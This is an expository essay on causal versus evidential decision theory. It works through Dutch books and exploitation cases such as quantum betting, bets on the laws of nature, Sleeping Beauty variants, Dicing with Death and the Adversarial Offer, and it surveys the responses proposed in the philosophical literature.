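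Suppose an agent can either refuse a bet or pay $1 to choose two different settings and receive $3.50 if the results agree. Whichever settings it chooses, it loses an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3.50 = 12.5 cents, so an EDT agent refuses.

A CDT agent's decision depends on how it explains the statistics. One explanation, superdeterminism, is that the particles carry instructions and something in the past correlates these with the settings people later choose, although the choice doesn't influence the instructions. A CDT agent that believes this holds its credences about the instructions fixed when it compares the three pairs of settings. The probabilities of agreement for the three pairs add up to at least 1, so the best pair has a probability of at least 1/3. The agent accepts the bet because that pair's causal expectation is at least $3.50/3 − $1, or about 17 cents. After 10,000 rounds it should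 expect to have lost about $1,250, with almost no chance of breaking even.

Other explanations avoid this conflict. In Bohmian mechanics, the setting of one detector can influence the result at the other, however far away. In retrocausal theories, the choice of setting influences the earlier state of the particles. In both theories, choosing the settings helps cause the results, so CDT uses the correct figure of a quarter and refuses the bet.

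In 2010, the physicist Eric Cavalcanti proposed a quantum analogue of Newcomb's problem and argued that CDT agents with certain causal beliefs should bet against quantum mechanics. In *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations* (2014), Ahmed and Caulton distinguish eight hypotheses about such experiments and find that three lead CDT into conflict with the statistics. They concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality, leads to this conflict.

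Few physicists accept superdeterminism, but Ahmed and Caulton argue that any credence above zero in one of their three hypotheses is enough to cause problems. In the bet above, for example, an agent might be 1% confident in superdeterminism and otherwise expect agreement a quarter of the time. Its causal probability for the best pair is then at least 0.99 × 1/4 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 25.08%, so it will pay $1 for a prize of $3.99 and lose a quarter of a cent on average. A bookmaker can make less from an agent with a smaller credence.

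### Betting on the laws

In a companion case by Ahmed, the agent bets on the laws of nature. In Williamson and Sandgren's version (*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, 2021), a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true. She must end a paper by endorsing or denying L, and cares only about being right. She should obviously endorse L, but a common form of CDT permits her to deny it.

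The problem comes from how this form of CDT works out what would happen if someone acted differently. It relies on David Lewis's account, which keeps the past as it was until shortly before the act and then allows a tiny violation of the actual laws, or "miracle", so that the act can take place. If L is true and determines that the scientist endorses it, she could have denied it only if something had violated L. In that case L would have been false, and her denial would have been right. Leaving aside some unusual cases, the possibilities are:

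| | L is true and she will endorse it | L is true and she will deny it | L is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she endorsed L, she would be | right | wrong | wrong |
| If she denied L, she would be | right | wrong | right |

Denying L is never worse, and it is better if L is false. So although she is 99% confident in L, only the remaining 1% affects the ranking. If she could stake $1 at even odds for or against L, she would bet against it and lose 98 cents on average.

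Alternatively, we can keep the laws fixed and suppose that the past would have been slightly different, a view the philosopher Cian Dorr defends. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that CDT then gives the answers Ahmed wants. But Williamson and Sandgren show that the same problem arises in a bet about history. On this view, a determinist who is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state could deny that it was, on the grounds that the past would have been different if she had.

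They propose two repairs and don't choose between them. One is to let counterfactuals describe impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are unchanged but the agent acts differently. The other is to treat the bet as about the actual world's laws, which stay the same whatever happens in other possible worlds. Either repair lets the scientist endorse L. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) also offers an account that keeps both the past and the laws fixed. But Suzie takes Bet 1 because she holds P fixed, so a causalist needs something more to prevent that loss.

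### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the difficulty extends beyond particular accounts of counterfactuals to every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and all the standard forms of CDT are such theories, and differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is probably true. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that the agent will now raise its hand. Elga considers two problems with the same options:

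- **Betting on the laws.** Raising the hand affirms D, and not raising it denies D. The agent wants to be right, so it should raise its hand.
- **Newcomb on the past.** The agent gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if it doesn't raise its hand. It can't affect H, so the reasoning that supports two-boxing tells it not to raise its hand.

Write R(X) for the probability of X on the supposition that the agent raises its hand, and N(X) for the probability of X on the supposition that it doesn't. Elga's proof then comes down to four steps:

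1. If the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true. So R(H) is at least R(D).
2. If the agent doesn't raise its hand and H is true, D must be false. So N(not D) is at least N(H).
3. To affirm D in the bet on the laws, the agent needs R(D) to be greater than N(not D).
4. To take the small bonus however large the other prize is, the agent needs N(H) to be at least R(H).

Together these give R(H) ≥ R(D) > N(not D) ≥ N(H) ≥ R(H), which would make R(H) greater than itself, which is impossible. So no theory of this kind can give both answers a causalist wants.

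Schwarz explains the underlying problem in *Decision-making under determinism*. Causalists want to hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, which seems to include both the past and the laws. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together determine the choice, so nobody can vary it while holding both fixed. Elga makes this precise by showing that if supposing either act leaves the agent's credences in H and D unchanged, steps 1 and 2 imply that P(D) ≤ P(H) ≤ 1 − P(D), so the agent can't be more than 50% confident in D.

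Elga, a causalist, sees workable ways to reject each part of the dilemma but wishes he didn't have to choose. One way is to adopt a theory that the proof doesn't cover, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both answers but faces its own counterexamples.

### Denying that there is a decision

James Joyce replies to Ahmed that an agent whose choice is already determined could not have done better, so there is no real decision to evaluate. He says an agent that is unsure about determinism should compare its options only on the assumption that determinism is false. An agent following this rule still two-boxes in ordinary cases, but if it is almost certain of determinism, it also still takes Bet 1, the losing bet.

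Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a case in which Joyce's advice looks much worse. An agent is almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should ignore the possibility of determinism and bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

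### Ignoring outcomes that break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson agree with Ahmed that a determinist should take Bet 2, but they think a causalist can accept this too. Their selective causal decision theory adds a step before the usual calculation. For each option, the agent ignores any state in which it is certain that taking the option would break the laws. It then rescales its credences in the remaining states to add to 1 and calculates the causal expectation as usual.

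When Suzie evaluates Bet 1, she ignores the state in which P is true, so she expects to lose $1. When she evaluates Bet 2, she ignores the state in which P is false, so she expects to gain $1. She takes Bet 2, and Simone refuses to bet on the car. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent isn't certain that any combination of choice and prediction would break the laws, so it ignores none of them and takes both boxes.

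Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. A case from Kment seems to support this doubt. In it, the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Finding the million after taking both boxes would then break the laws, and so would finding nothing after taking one. With those outcomes ruled out, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Elga likewise lists selective CDT among the theories that don't recommend two-boxing in Newcomb on the past.

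The theory also depends on certainty. If Suzie is only 99% confident that the past determines her choice, Sandgren and Williamson don't commit to an answer. If she may ignore only outcomes she is certain would break the laws, she takes Bet 1 and almost always loses. If high confidence is enough, she can take Bet 2, but someone then has to say how high it must be.

Kment finds a losing bet that selective CDT accepts even when the agent is certain of determinism. Yesterday, someone tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising an arm wins $1 if the coin landed heads or if P is true, where P says that the past determines that the agent won't raise its arm. Keeping the arm down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and P is true. An agent that raises its arm therefore wins 40% of the time, and one that keeps it down wins 60% of the time. But winning and losing are both consistent with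 the laws of nature whichever the agent does, so selective CDT has no outcome to ignore and prefers raising the arm, as ordinary CDT does. Selective CDT also accepts the quantum bet, because agreement and disagreement are both consistent with those laws for every pair of settings.

### Making the rule depend on determinism

Kment proposes that an agent should evaluate each option assuming that the option is compatible with everything the decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. The agent then follows EDT if it is certain its choice is predetermined, and CDT if it is certain its choice isn't. If it is unsure, it combines the option's EDT and CDT values, weighting them by how likely it thinks predetermination is, given that the option is compatible with the past and the laws.

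This stops Suzie's loss, the ticket offer and Kment's own coin bet. It also stops the quantum bet if the agent believes in a form of superdeterminism that fixes its choice. But it makes any agent that is certain of determinism take only one box, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. With a 99% accurate predictor, such an agent values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000. An agent that is certain its choice isn't predetermined and 50% confident that the million is there values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000.

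If an agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not determinism is true, Kment's formula favours taking one box once the agent is more than about 0.2% confident that its choice is predetermined. Few people could rule out determinism that firmly, so in practice most people who followed Kment's theory would take one box.

The formula also treats a predetermined choice quite differently from one that the past makes 99.99% likely. Kment accepts this difference because the past and the laws of nature rule out the other options only in the first case. But a seller can exploit an agent that is certain its choice isn't predetermined, because such an agent follows CDT and so buys a box in the Adversarial Offer even if the seller's predictions are right 99.99% of the time. Kment doesn't claim to have solved such cases.

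### Fusco's answer to Elga

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* still recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, but rejects the assumption that the agent has the same credences when it acts in each of Elga's two problems. The prizes on offer can change what an agent expects to do, and so change its beliefs about anything correlated with its choice.

Fusco illustrates this with someone in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the person to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected them to go. Someone who becomes sure of staying will think the money is in Hoboken, and someone who becomes sure of going will think it is in Secaucus. Each choice therefore looks best to a person who is sure of making it. Fusco's version of CDT permits any choice with this property, whatever the agent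 expected to do at first.

In the bet on the laws, the agent can therefore become confident that it will raise its hand, and hence that H is true. In Newcomb on the past, it becomes confident that it won't raise its hand, and hence that H is false. By the time it acts, its credences differ between the two problems, and Elga's chain of inequalities no longer connects them. If the agent faces both problems at once, the prizes are added together, which creates a new problem where keeping its hand down is not necessarily better in every state.

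This answers the proof as Elga states it, but not his result about holding both the past and the laws fixed. That result concerns a single set of credences, so it also applies to the credences the agent ends up with. Fusco leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise.

Fusco's approach doesn't prevent Suzie's loss either. If she is sure she will take Bet 1, it still looks $9 better than Bet 2. If she is sure she will take Bet 2, she concludes that P is true, so Bet 1 would win $10 instead of $1. Bet 1 is therefore the only choice that passes Fusco's test, and it always loses $1.

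## Bets offered to a person who may face the same choice twice

An agent's choice can also correlate with another choice by the same agent. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

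"Halfers" answer 1/2. David Lewis argued that waking gives Beauty no reason to change the 50% confidence she had on Sunday, because she already knew that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed.

"Thirders", including Elga, answer 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga also pointed out that they could toss the coin on Monday night without changing when she wakes. If she learned it was Monday, she should be 50% confident that the coin would land heads. So "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally likely, and each has a probability of 1/3.

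*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) defends the halfer answer and objects to counting wakings. A game that pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails pays out a third of its money on heads, but the coin is still fair.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Hitchcock argues for the thirder answer with a Dutch book in *Beauty and the Bets* (2004). On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 if the coin landed heads.

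| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 | $15 |
| Monday bet | $10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday bet | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer considers each ticket exactly fair, so the bookmaker can add a cent to make her want it.

If she follows CDT, she reasons that buying a ticket now can't affect what she does at any other waking. Whatever she does then, this ticket gains $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, for an average of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $10 = $0. The extra cent makes the average gain positive, so she buys the ticket.

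If she follows EDT, she notices that she will have the same information and reasons at both wakings, so she will almost certainly make the same choice. Buying now means buying twice if the coin landed tails. Her average payoff from buying is then 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5, so she refuses.

The CDT halfer can lose money even if she foresees the whole sequence of bets, though she would lose nothing by refusing them all. On Sunday, she knows that she will buy at every waking, which will gain her $10 on heads and lose her $20 on tails, an average loss of $5. The Sunday ticket evens out the two outcomes so that she loses about $5 either way, and she buys it because of the extra cent.

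In Hitchcock's setup, the bookmaker sleeps and wakes with Beauty and takes the same drug, so his bets don't depend on knowing anything she doesn't. A seemingly similar trick against thirders does. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 on heads, and on Monday a $20 ticket that pays $30 on tails, so she loses $5 however the coin lands. But he has to know that it is Monday. If he also sells the second ticket on Tuesday, she comes out $5 ahead on tails. If she knows that he sells it only on Mondays, she can infer the day from the offer, so her confidence in tails falls to 1/2 and she refuses.

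In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz denies that vulnerability to Dutch books makes Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. This fits his view that an agent should treat its choices at other times as it would treat another player's choices.

### Matching the credence to the decision rule

Briggs (2010) showed that which bets Beauty accepts depends on both her credence and her decision rule. Suppose a bet pays X in a possible world W, where Beauty wakes N times. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that CDT thirders and EDT halfers both accept the bet if the sum of P(W) × N × X over all worlds is positive, where P(W) is the halfer's credence. The thirder includes N in her credence because she gives more weight to worlds with more wakings, while the EDT halfer includes it in the payoff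 because she expects to make the bet N times.

The other two pairs count N either never or twice:

| Beauty | Weight of $1 per waking on tails, compared with $1 on heads |
|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 1 |
| Thirder with CDT | 2 |
| Halfer with EDT | 2 |
| Thirder with EDT | 4 |

On Sunday, everyone gives tails a weight of 2, because each waking bet will be offered twice if the coin lands tails. An agent who uses a different weight on waking therefore disagrees with her Sunday self, and a bookmaker can profit from the disagreement.

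In Briggs's Dutch book against EDT thirders, the Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An EDT thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0, so a small bonus persuades her to accept, and she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. Briggs also proved that the two pairs with a weight of 2 are immune to Dutch books if Beauty has the same information at every waking.

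*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) reaches the thirder answer by assuming that Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − f, and tails by (1 + f)². Her wealth grows fastest in the long run when f = 1/3, which is also the best stake for someone who bets once and is 2/3 confident of tails. However, an EDT halfer would choose the same stake because she counts both wakings, so this calculation doesn't favour thirders over her.

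### Conitzer's book against EDT

Conitzer found a Dutch book against both EDT halfers and EDT thirders. In this version, Beauty wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

On Sunday, the bookmaker sells a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if that coin landed on "opposite".

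| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | $22 | −$20 |
| Monday bet | −$24 | $9 |
| Tuesday bet | no bet | $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely sequences remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. In two of these, the second coin landed on "opposite". Halfers and thirders should agree on this, because each sequence contains exactly one white room.

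- CDT values the ticket at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so she refuses.
- EDT takes buying in the white room as evidence that she also buys in the black one, so the ticket is worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, and she buys.

The EDT agent's mistake is to count her black-room purchases selectively. Buying in a black room loses $24 if the sequence is black then grey, but she has ruled out that sequence because her room is white. She therefore counts only the black-room purchases that win. On Sunday, she would have valued a policy of always buying at 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $24 = −$3.

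Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable unless she has some special reason to think the colour matters. Similarly, someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should expect her to be kind to people on her right. The Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would choose alike in both rooms.

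Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. One twin wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. If both follow EDT, the account loses $2 for certain. A sure loss by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss by one, but conflicting interests can't explain the twins' loss as they can in a prisoner's dilemma.

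### Korzukhin's book against CDT thirders

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) uses a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty to construct a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT. Hitchcock's Dutch book already exploits halfers who follow CDT, so a causalist can't escape by switching credences. Korzukhin argues that CDT goes wrong by letting the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice.

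An example, which isn't Korzukhin's, illustrates the diagnosis. Suppose the researchers always wake Beauty on both days. Each time, she can press a left button, press a right button or do nothing. Pressing the same button on both days costs her $2, pressing different buttons wins her $10, and pressing a button on only one day wins her $2. She can't randomise, and she knows she will do the same thing both times.

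Let l, r and n be her credences that she presses left, presses right or does nothing on the other day. Her causal expectations in dollars are:

- left: 10r − 2l + 2n
- right: 10l − 2r + 2n
- nothing: 2l + 2r

The first two average 4(l + r) + 2n, which is $2 more than the value of doing nothing, because l + r + n = 1. At least one button therefore always looks better than doing nothing. Beauty presses a button, presses it again on the other day and loses $2. Her calculation relies on the $10 and $2 prizes, which she knows she won't get. EDT counts only the outcomes in which she does the same thing on both days, so it recommends doing nothing. The coin plays no part here, so it doesn't matter whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

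### When waking choices agree with the best advance plan

Beauty would do better in the button game if she could randomise. Tossing a fair coin at each waking to choose a button gives her an even chance of −$2 or $10, for an average of $4, and no other plan has a higher average. If she expects to toss a coin on the other day, each button is worth $4 under CDT and doing nothing is worth $2, so she has no reason to abandon the plan.

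This is an instance of a general result. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study problems in which an agent forgets things it knew earlier, building on a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. In these problems, the best advance plan is always an equilibrium, meaning that the agent never wants to depart from it, for two combinations:

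- CDT with generalised thirding, which counts a possible history once for every decision point in it that matches the agent's current information.
- EDT with generalised double halving, which counts each such history only once and then divides its probability among those points.

The EDT agent in this result assumes that changing its choice also changes what it does at other points where it has exactly the same information, but nowhere else. Conitzer thought this assumption unreasonable for white and black rooms.

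The result doesn't guarantee that either agent will find the best plan. Suppose Beauty wins $10 for pressing a green button on both days, $5 for pressing a red one on both days, and nothing for pressing one of each. If she expects to press red on the other day, CDT recommends red now, and she wins only $5. EDT recommends green, but an EDT agent can also settle for a worse plan when it has different information at the two points. Finding the best plan can also be computationally infeasible, while standard machine-learning gradient methods can search for a CDT equilibrium.

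Tewolde and colleagues think artificial agents may face such problems in practice. For privacy reasons, a driving assistant may have to delete what it learns about the driver, and copies of one program may act in different places without sharing information. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that agents like these should judge each action by its effect on the value of the whole plan, as calculated before the game starts.

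Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the idea to problems with predictors. An agent that may be the predictor's simulation is in a position like Beauty's, because the same choice may occur twice. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with suitable beliefs about which copy it is can follow CDT and still act on the policy that was best in advance.

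### A halfer who gives up CDT

Zhang defends the halfer answer against Hitchcock's book by rejecting CDT for this problem, for three reasons.

The first argument is that causalists usually hold fixed things that have already happened. If today is Monday, Tuesday's choice hasn't happened yet, and both Zhang's halfer and thirders think today is probably Monday (with probabilities 3/4 and 2/3). This argument isn't persuasive, because CDT holds fixed whatever the choice can't affect, including future events, and the drug stops Monday's choice from affecting Tuesday's.

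Zhang also argues that a CDT halfer who learned about the bets would avoid losing by refusing to take part in the experiment or asking the researchers to stop it. But she could also avoid losing by declining the bets. Having to leave the experiment to protect herself from her own choices is the same weakness that Spencer found in the agent who takes $35 to stay out of a room where she could get $40 for free.

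Zhang's last reason is stronger. If tails led to 100 wakings, a CDT halfer would still accept the waking bet at every waking, gaining $10 on heads but losing a total of $1,000 on tails, while an EDT halfer would refuse it.

However, Zhang's combination of views is exploitable. Zhang holds that a halfer who learns that it is Monday should become 2/3 confident of heads. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, devised a book in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering the second bet. For example, the Sunday bet could win $15 on tails and lose $15 on heads, and the Monday bet win $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails. Zhang's halfer thinks both bets are fair, but together they lose $5 either way. Following EDT doesn't protect her, because she makes the second bet only once. The only halfers who avoid the loss are "double halfers", who stay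 at 1/2 after learning the day. Zhang rejects double halfing and doesn't discuss Conitzer's book, which also works against double halfers who follow EDT.

### Which pairs survive

In the table, "safe" means that Beauty refuses at least one of the bets needed for the sure loss.

| | Hitchcock | Draper and Pust | Briggs | Conitzer | Korzukhin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | loses | loses unless a double halfer | safe | safe | not the target |
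| Thirder with CDT | safe | safe | safe | safe | loses |
| Halfer with EDT | safe | loses unless a double halfer | safe | loses | not the target |
| Thirder with EDT | safe | safe | loses | loses | not the target |

Every pair in the table loses to at least one book, so the table doesn't favour EDT over CDT. The CDT halfer loses money in Hitchcock's book by ignoring the correlation between wakings. In Conitzer's book, the EDT agent loses by taking that correlation into account, and CDT agents avoid the loss by ignoring it.

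The first four books also depend on Beauty's credences or on what she thinks her choice reveals about other wakings. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer accepts the Adversarial Offer whatever his credences are, so the offer is stronger evidence against CDT than Hitchcock's book. Conitzer's book doesn't give causalists an answer to the Adversarial Offer, because Conitzer doubts that the book can be adapted to cases where the choice is evidence about a predictor's forecast.

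## How causal decision theorists can block the loss

To answer the Adversarial Offer, a causalist has to change either the buyer's options or the rule the buyer uses to choose among them. Ideally, the change would prevent both the average loss of 25 cents when the buyer buys a box and the certain loss of 20 cents when he pays on Monday to cancel the offer. It should also preserve the causalist's choice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since little of his position would remain without it.

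### Tossing a coin

The simplest idea is for the buyer to choose between B1 and B2 by flipping a fair coin. The seller always fills at least one of the boxes, so if she can't predict how the coin will land, the buyer gets a full box at least half the time. The buyer then gains at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average.

But CDT gives the buyer no reason to toss a coin. The causal expectation of tossing is the average of the causal expectations of B1 and B2, which is never higher than the larger of the two. A buyer who thinks B1 is slightly more likely to be full will buy B1. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he will consider the coin only if the boxes are exactly tied, and even then he may break the tie in a way the seller can predict, such as alphabetical order. The seller can also break a tie herself by adding a cent to B1.

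### Dicing with Death

Ahmed based a counterexample to CDT on this indifference to coins. In Dicing with Death (2014), the man who has met Death in Damascus can pay a merchant a small fee to toss a coin that will decide which city he goes to. Death can predict which city the man would choose himself, but not how the coin will land.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation with survival worth 10 units and death worth 0. If a is the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo, the causal expectations are:

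- stay in Damascus: 10a
- go to Aleppo: 10 − 10a
- toss the coin: 5 − the fee

Under CDT, the values of going to the two cities average 5, so one city is always worth at least 5 and the coin toss is never the best option. Yet a man who picks a city himself will almost certainly die, while one who tosses a coin has an even chance of living. Under EDT, he would pay nearly 5 units for the toss. Similarly, if someone sold coin tosses for a cent, a CDT buyer facing the Adversarial Offer would decline to buy one. He would lose 25 cents on average, when he could have gained 49 by tossing.

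Lu replies that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death predicts people so well. Lu thinks that the intuition in favour of the coin weakens once we have one, and that a causalist may reasonably accept CDT's answer. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the predictor is a nearly infallible Death, but less so when it is the seller, who could reach 55% accuracy with ordinary statistics about people's choices. It is easy to see why those statistics wouldn't help her predict a coin.

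Solomon doubts that the coin is a good deal even for the man in Damascus. If the man goes to Aleppo, his chance of dying is already either 0 or 1, depending on Death's book. The coin changes that chance to 1/2, which helps him if the book lists Aleppo and hurts him if it doesn't. The two cases balance only while he is undecided. Once he has settled on Aleppo, he should think the book probably lists Aleppo, so the coin is a clear improvement.

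Schwarz's reply, *Dicing with death*, starts from the fact that a CDT agent can't settle on either city. If he stays evenly undecided, something other than deliberation must eventually send him one way. In William Harper's phrase, he has "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". (Harper's agent is a woman.) The result depends on what Death can foresee:

| Death can foresee | Average if CDT leaves him undecided | Average under EDT |
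|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 if he picks a city |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better than EDT in the first two versions and worse in the third. But only the third resembles the Adversarial Offer with a coin added, because the seller predicts the buyer's final choice however the buyer makes it.

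Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in that version. A man who is undecided between the cities can be sure that he will meet Death, so every definite choice looks better than staying undecided. But no definite choice is stable. For example, if he expects to toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks just as safe and saves the fee. Schwarz also considers a more extreme case in which the man loses both arms if he tosses the coin, which an EDT agent might still accept. In such cases CDT may give no recommendation, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options.

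### Sellers who punish randomising

If buyers started tossing coins, the seller could adapt by penalising those who did. Nozick stipulated in 1969 that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises. Neal finds this as odd as penalising anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms, but the seller has a commercial motive for such a policy.

Suppose the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but his decision to use one may be as predictable as any other. She then profits on average from anyone who buys. But a CDT buyer may not buy, because he can no longer be sure that one of the boxes is full. If r is his credence that she predicted a toss, his probabilities that B1 and B2 are full add up to at least 1 − r, so he expects to gain at least 1.5 × (1 − r) − 1 dollars from buying the better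 box. This bound guarantees a sale only if r is below 1/3.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest remedy is for the seller to watch the buyer. If she sees him take out a coin, or detects the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe", she empties both boxes. Tossing a coin then causes him to lose about a dollar, which CDT takes into account, so he never tosses. The original proof then applies again, and he buys a box at an average loss of 25 cents. They see no reason to think this kind of observation is less realistic than prediction.

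She could also raise the prize to make up for his suspicion that the boxes are empty. If r is 1/2 and the prize is $5, he expects to gain at least 0.25 × $5 − $1 = $0.25 by buying the better box. A seller with 90% accuracy would pay out no more than 50 cents per sale on average. But she would need to know roughly how suspicious he is.

### Taking only ratifiable options

An option is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best once the agent is sure of choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Some causal decision theorists therefore restrict CDT to ratifiable options.

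All three of the buyer's options are unstable, so none passes this test. The table gives his causal expectations once he is sure of each choice, assuming the seller's mistakes are evenly split between the other two forecasts.

| He is sure that he will | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.62 | $0 |
| buy B2 | $1.62 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| refuse | $1.62 | $1.62 | $0 |

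If the buyer can also toss an unpredictable coin and the seller doesn't punish him for it, tossing is the only ratifiable option. If she leaves the boxes empty when she predicts a toss, tossing isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who is sure he will toss would rather keep his dollar. A ratificationist could insist that the buyer must be able to hide whether he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well say that nobody can face a problem like Newcomb's, or that such problems don't matter.

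Restricting the buyer to ratifiable options would protect him if there were any. Once he is sure he will choose an option, its causal and conditional expectations are equal. A ratifiable option is then worth at least as much as refusing, so it can't lose him money on average. But here the restriction rules out every option, including refusing.

Schwarz's extra rule, which ranks unstable states by what the agent should expect while in them, could help here. It makes tossing the coin the best choice in Dicing with Death. Schwarz doesn't apply it to the Adversarial Offer when he proposes the rule, but the result is easy to work out. A buyer who is sure of buying either box expects to lose 25 cents, and one who is sure of refusing expects to lose nothing. The buyer therefore refuses on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the extra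 rule doesn't apply because a ratifiable option is available.

However, the extra rule amounts to following EDT whenever no option is ratifiable, which can lead the agent to take only the opaque box in variants of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent may also take the opaque box with an envelope in place of the transparent box. The envelope holds $2,000 if the predictor forecast "both boxes" and nothing otherwise, and the opaque box is empty if she forecast "envelope". An agent sure of taking both boxes would rather have the envelope, and one sure of taking the envelope would rather have the $1,000 in the transparent box. No option is ratifiable, so the agent takes the opaque box alone, which has the highest conditional expectation, even though taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more whatever the forecast. A causalist could fix this by first discarding any option that does worse than another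 in every state, but the agent would still be relying on a rule borrowed from EDT to turn down the seller's boxes.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which agents learn from their own inclinations. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later used the model to defend versions of CDT. Solomon, who also favours this approach, describes it as a loop:

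1. Calculate the causal expectation of every option.
2. Become more confident of choosing whichever option looks best.
3. Update beliefs about the predictor accordingly.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

In *Death in Damascus*, the man ends up thinking he is equally likely to choose either city, and he is indifferent between them. The process also helps in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007), a well-known counterexample to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to kill them, but not if he is one himself, and he thinks almost anyone who would press the button is a psychopath. In Solomon's numbers, pressing is worth −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul begins 95% confident that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing has a causal expectation of 45. But leaning towards pressing makes him suspect that he is one, and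 he ends up about 95% sure that he won't press.

Deliberation hurts the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Paul has only one risky option, which looks worse as he leans towards it, but the buyer has two boxes to choose from, and whenever one looks worse the other looks better. At every step at least one box looks better than refusing, so the buyer becomes steadily less likely to refuse. He ends up sure that he will buy, evenly undecided between the boxes, and convinced that each is worth at least 50 cents more than it costs.

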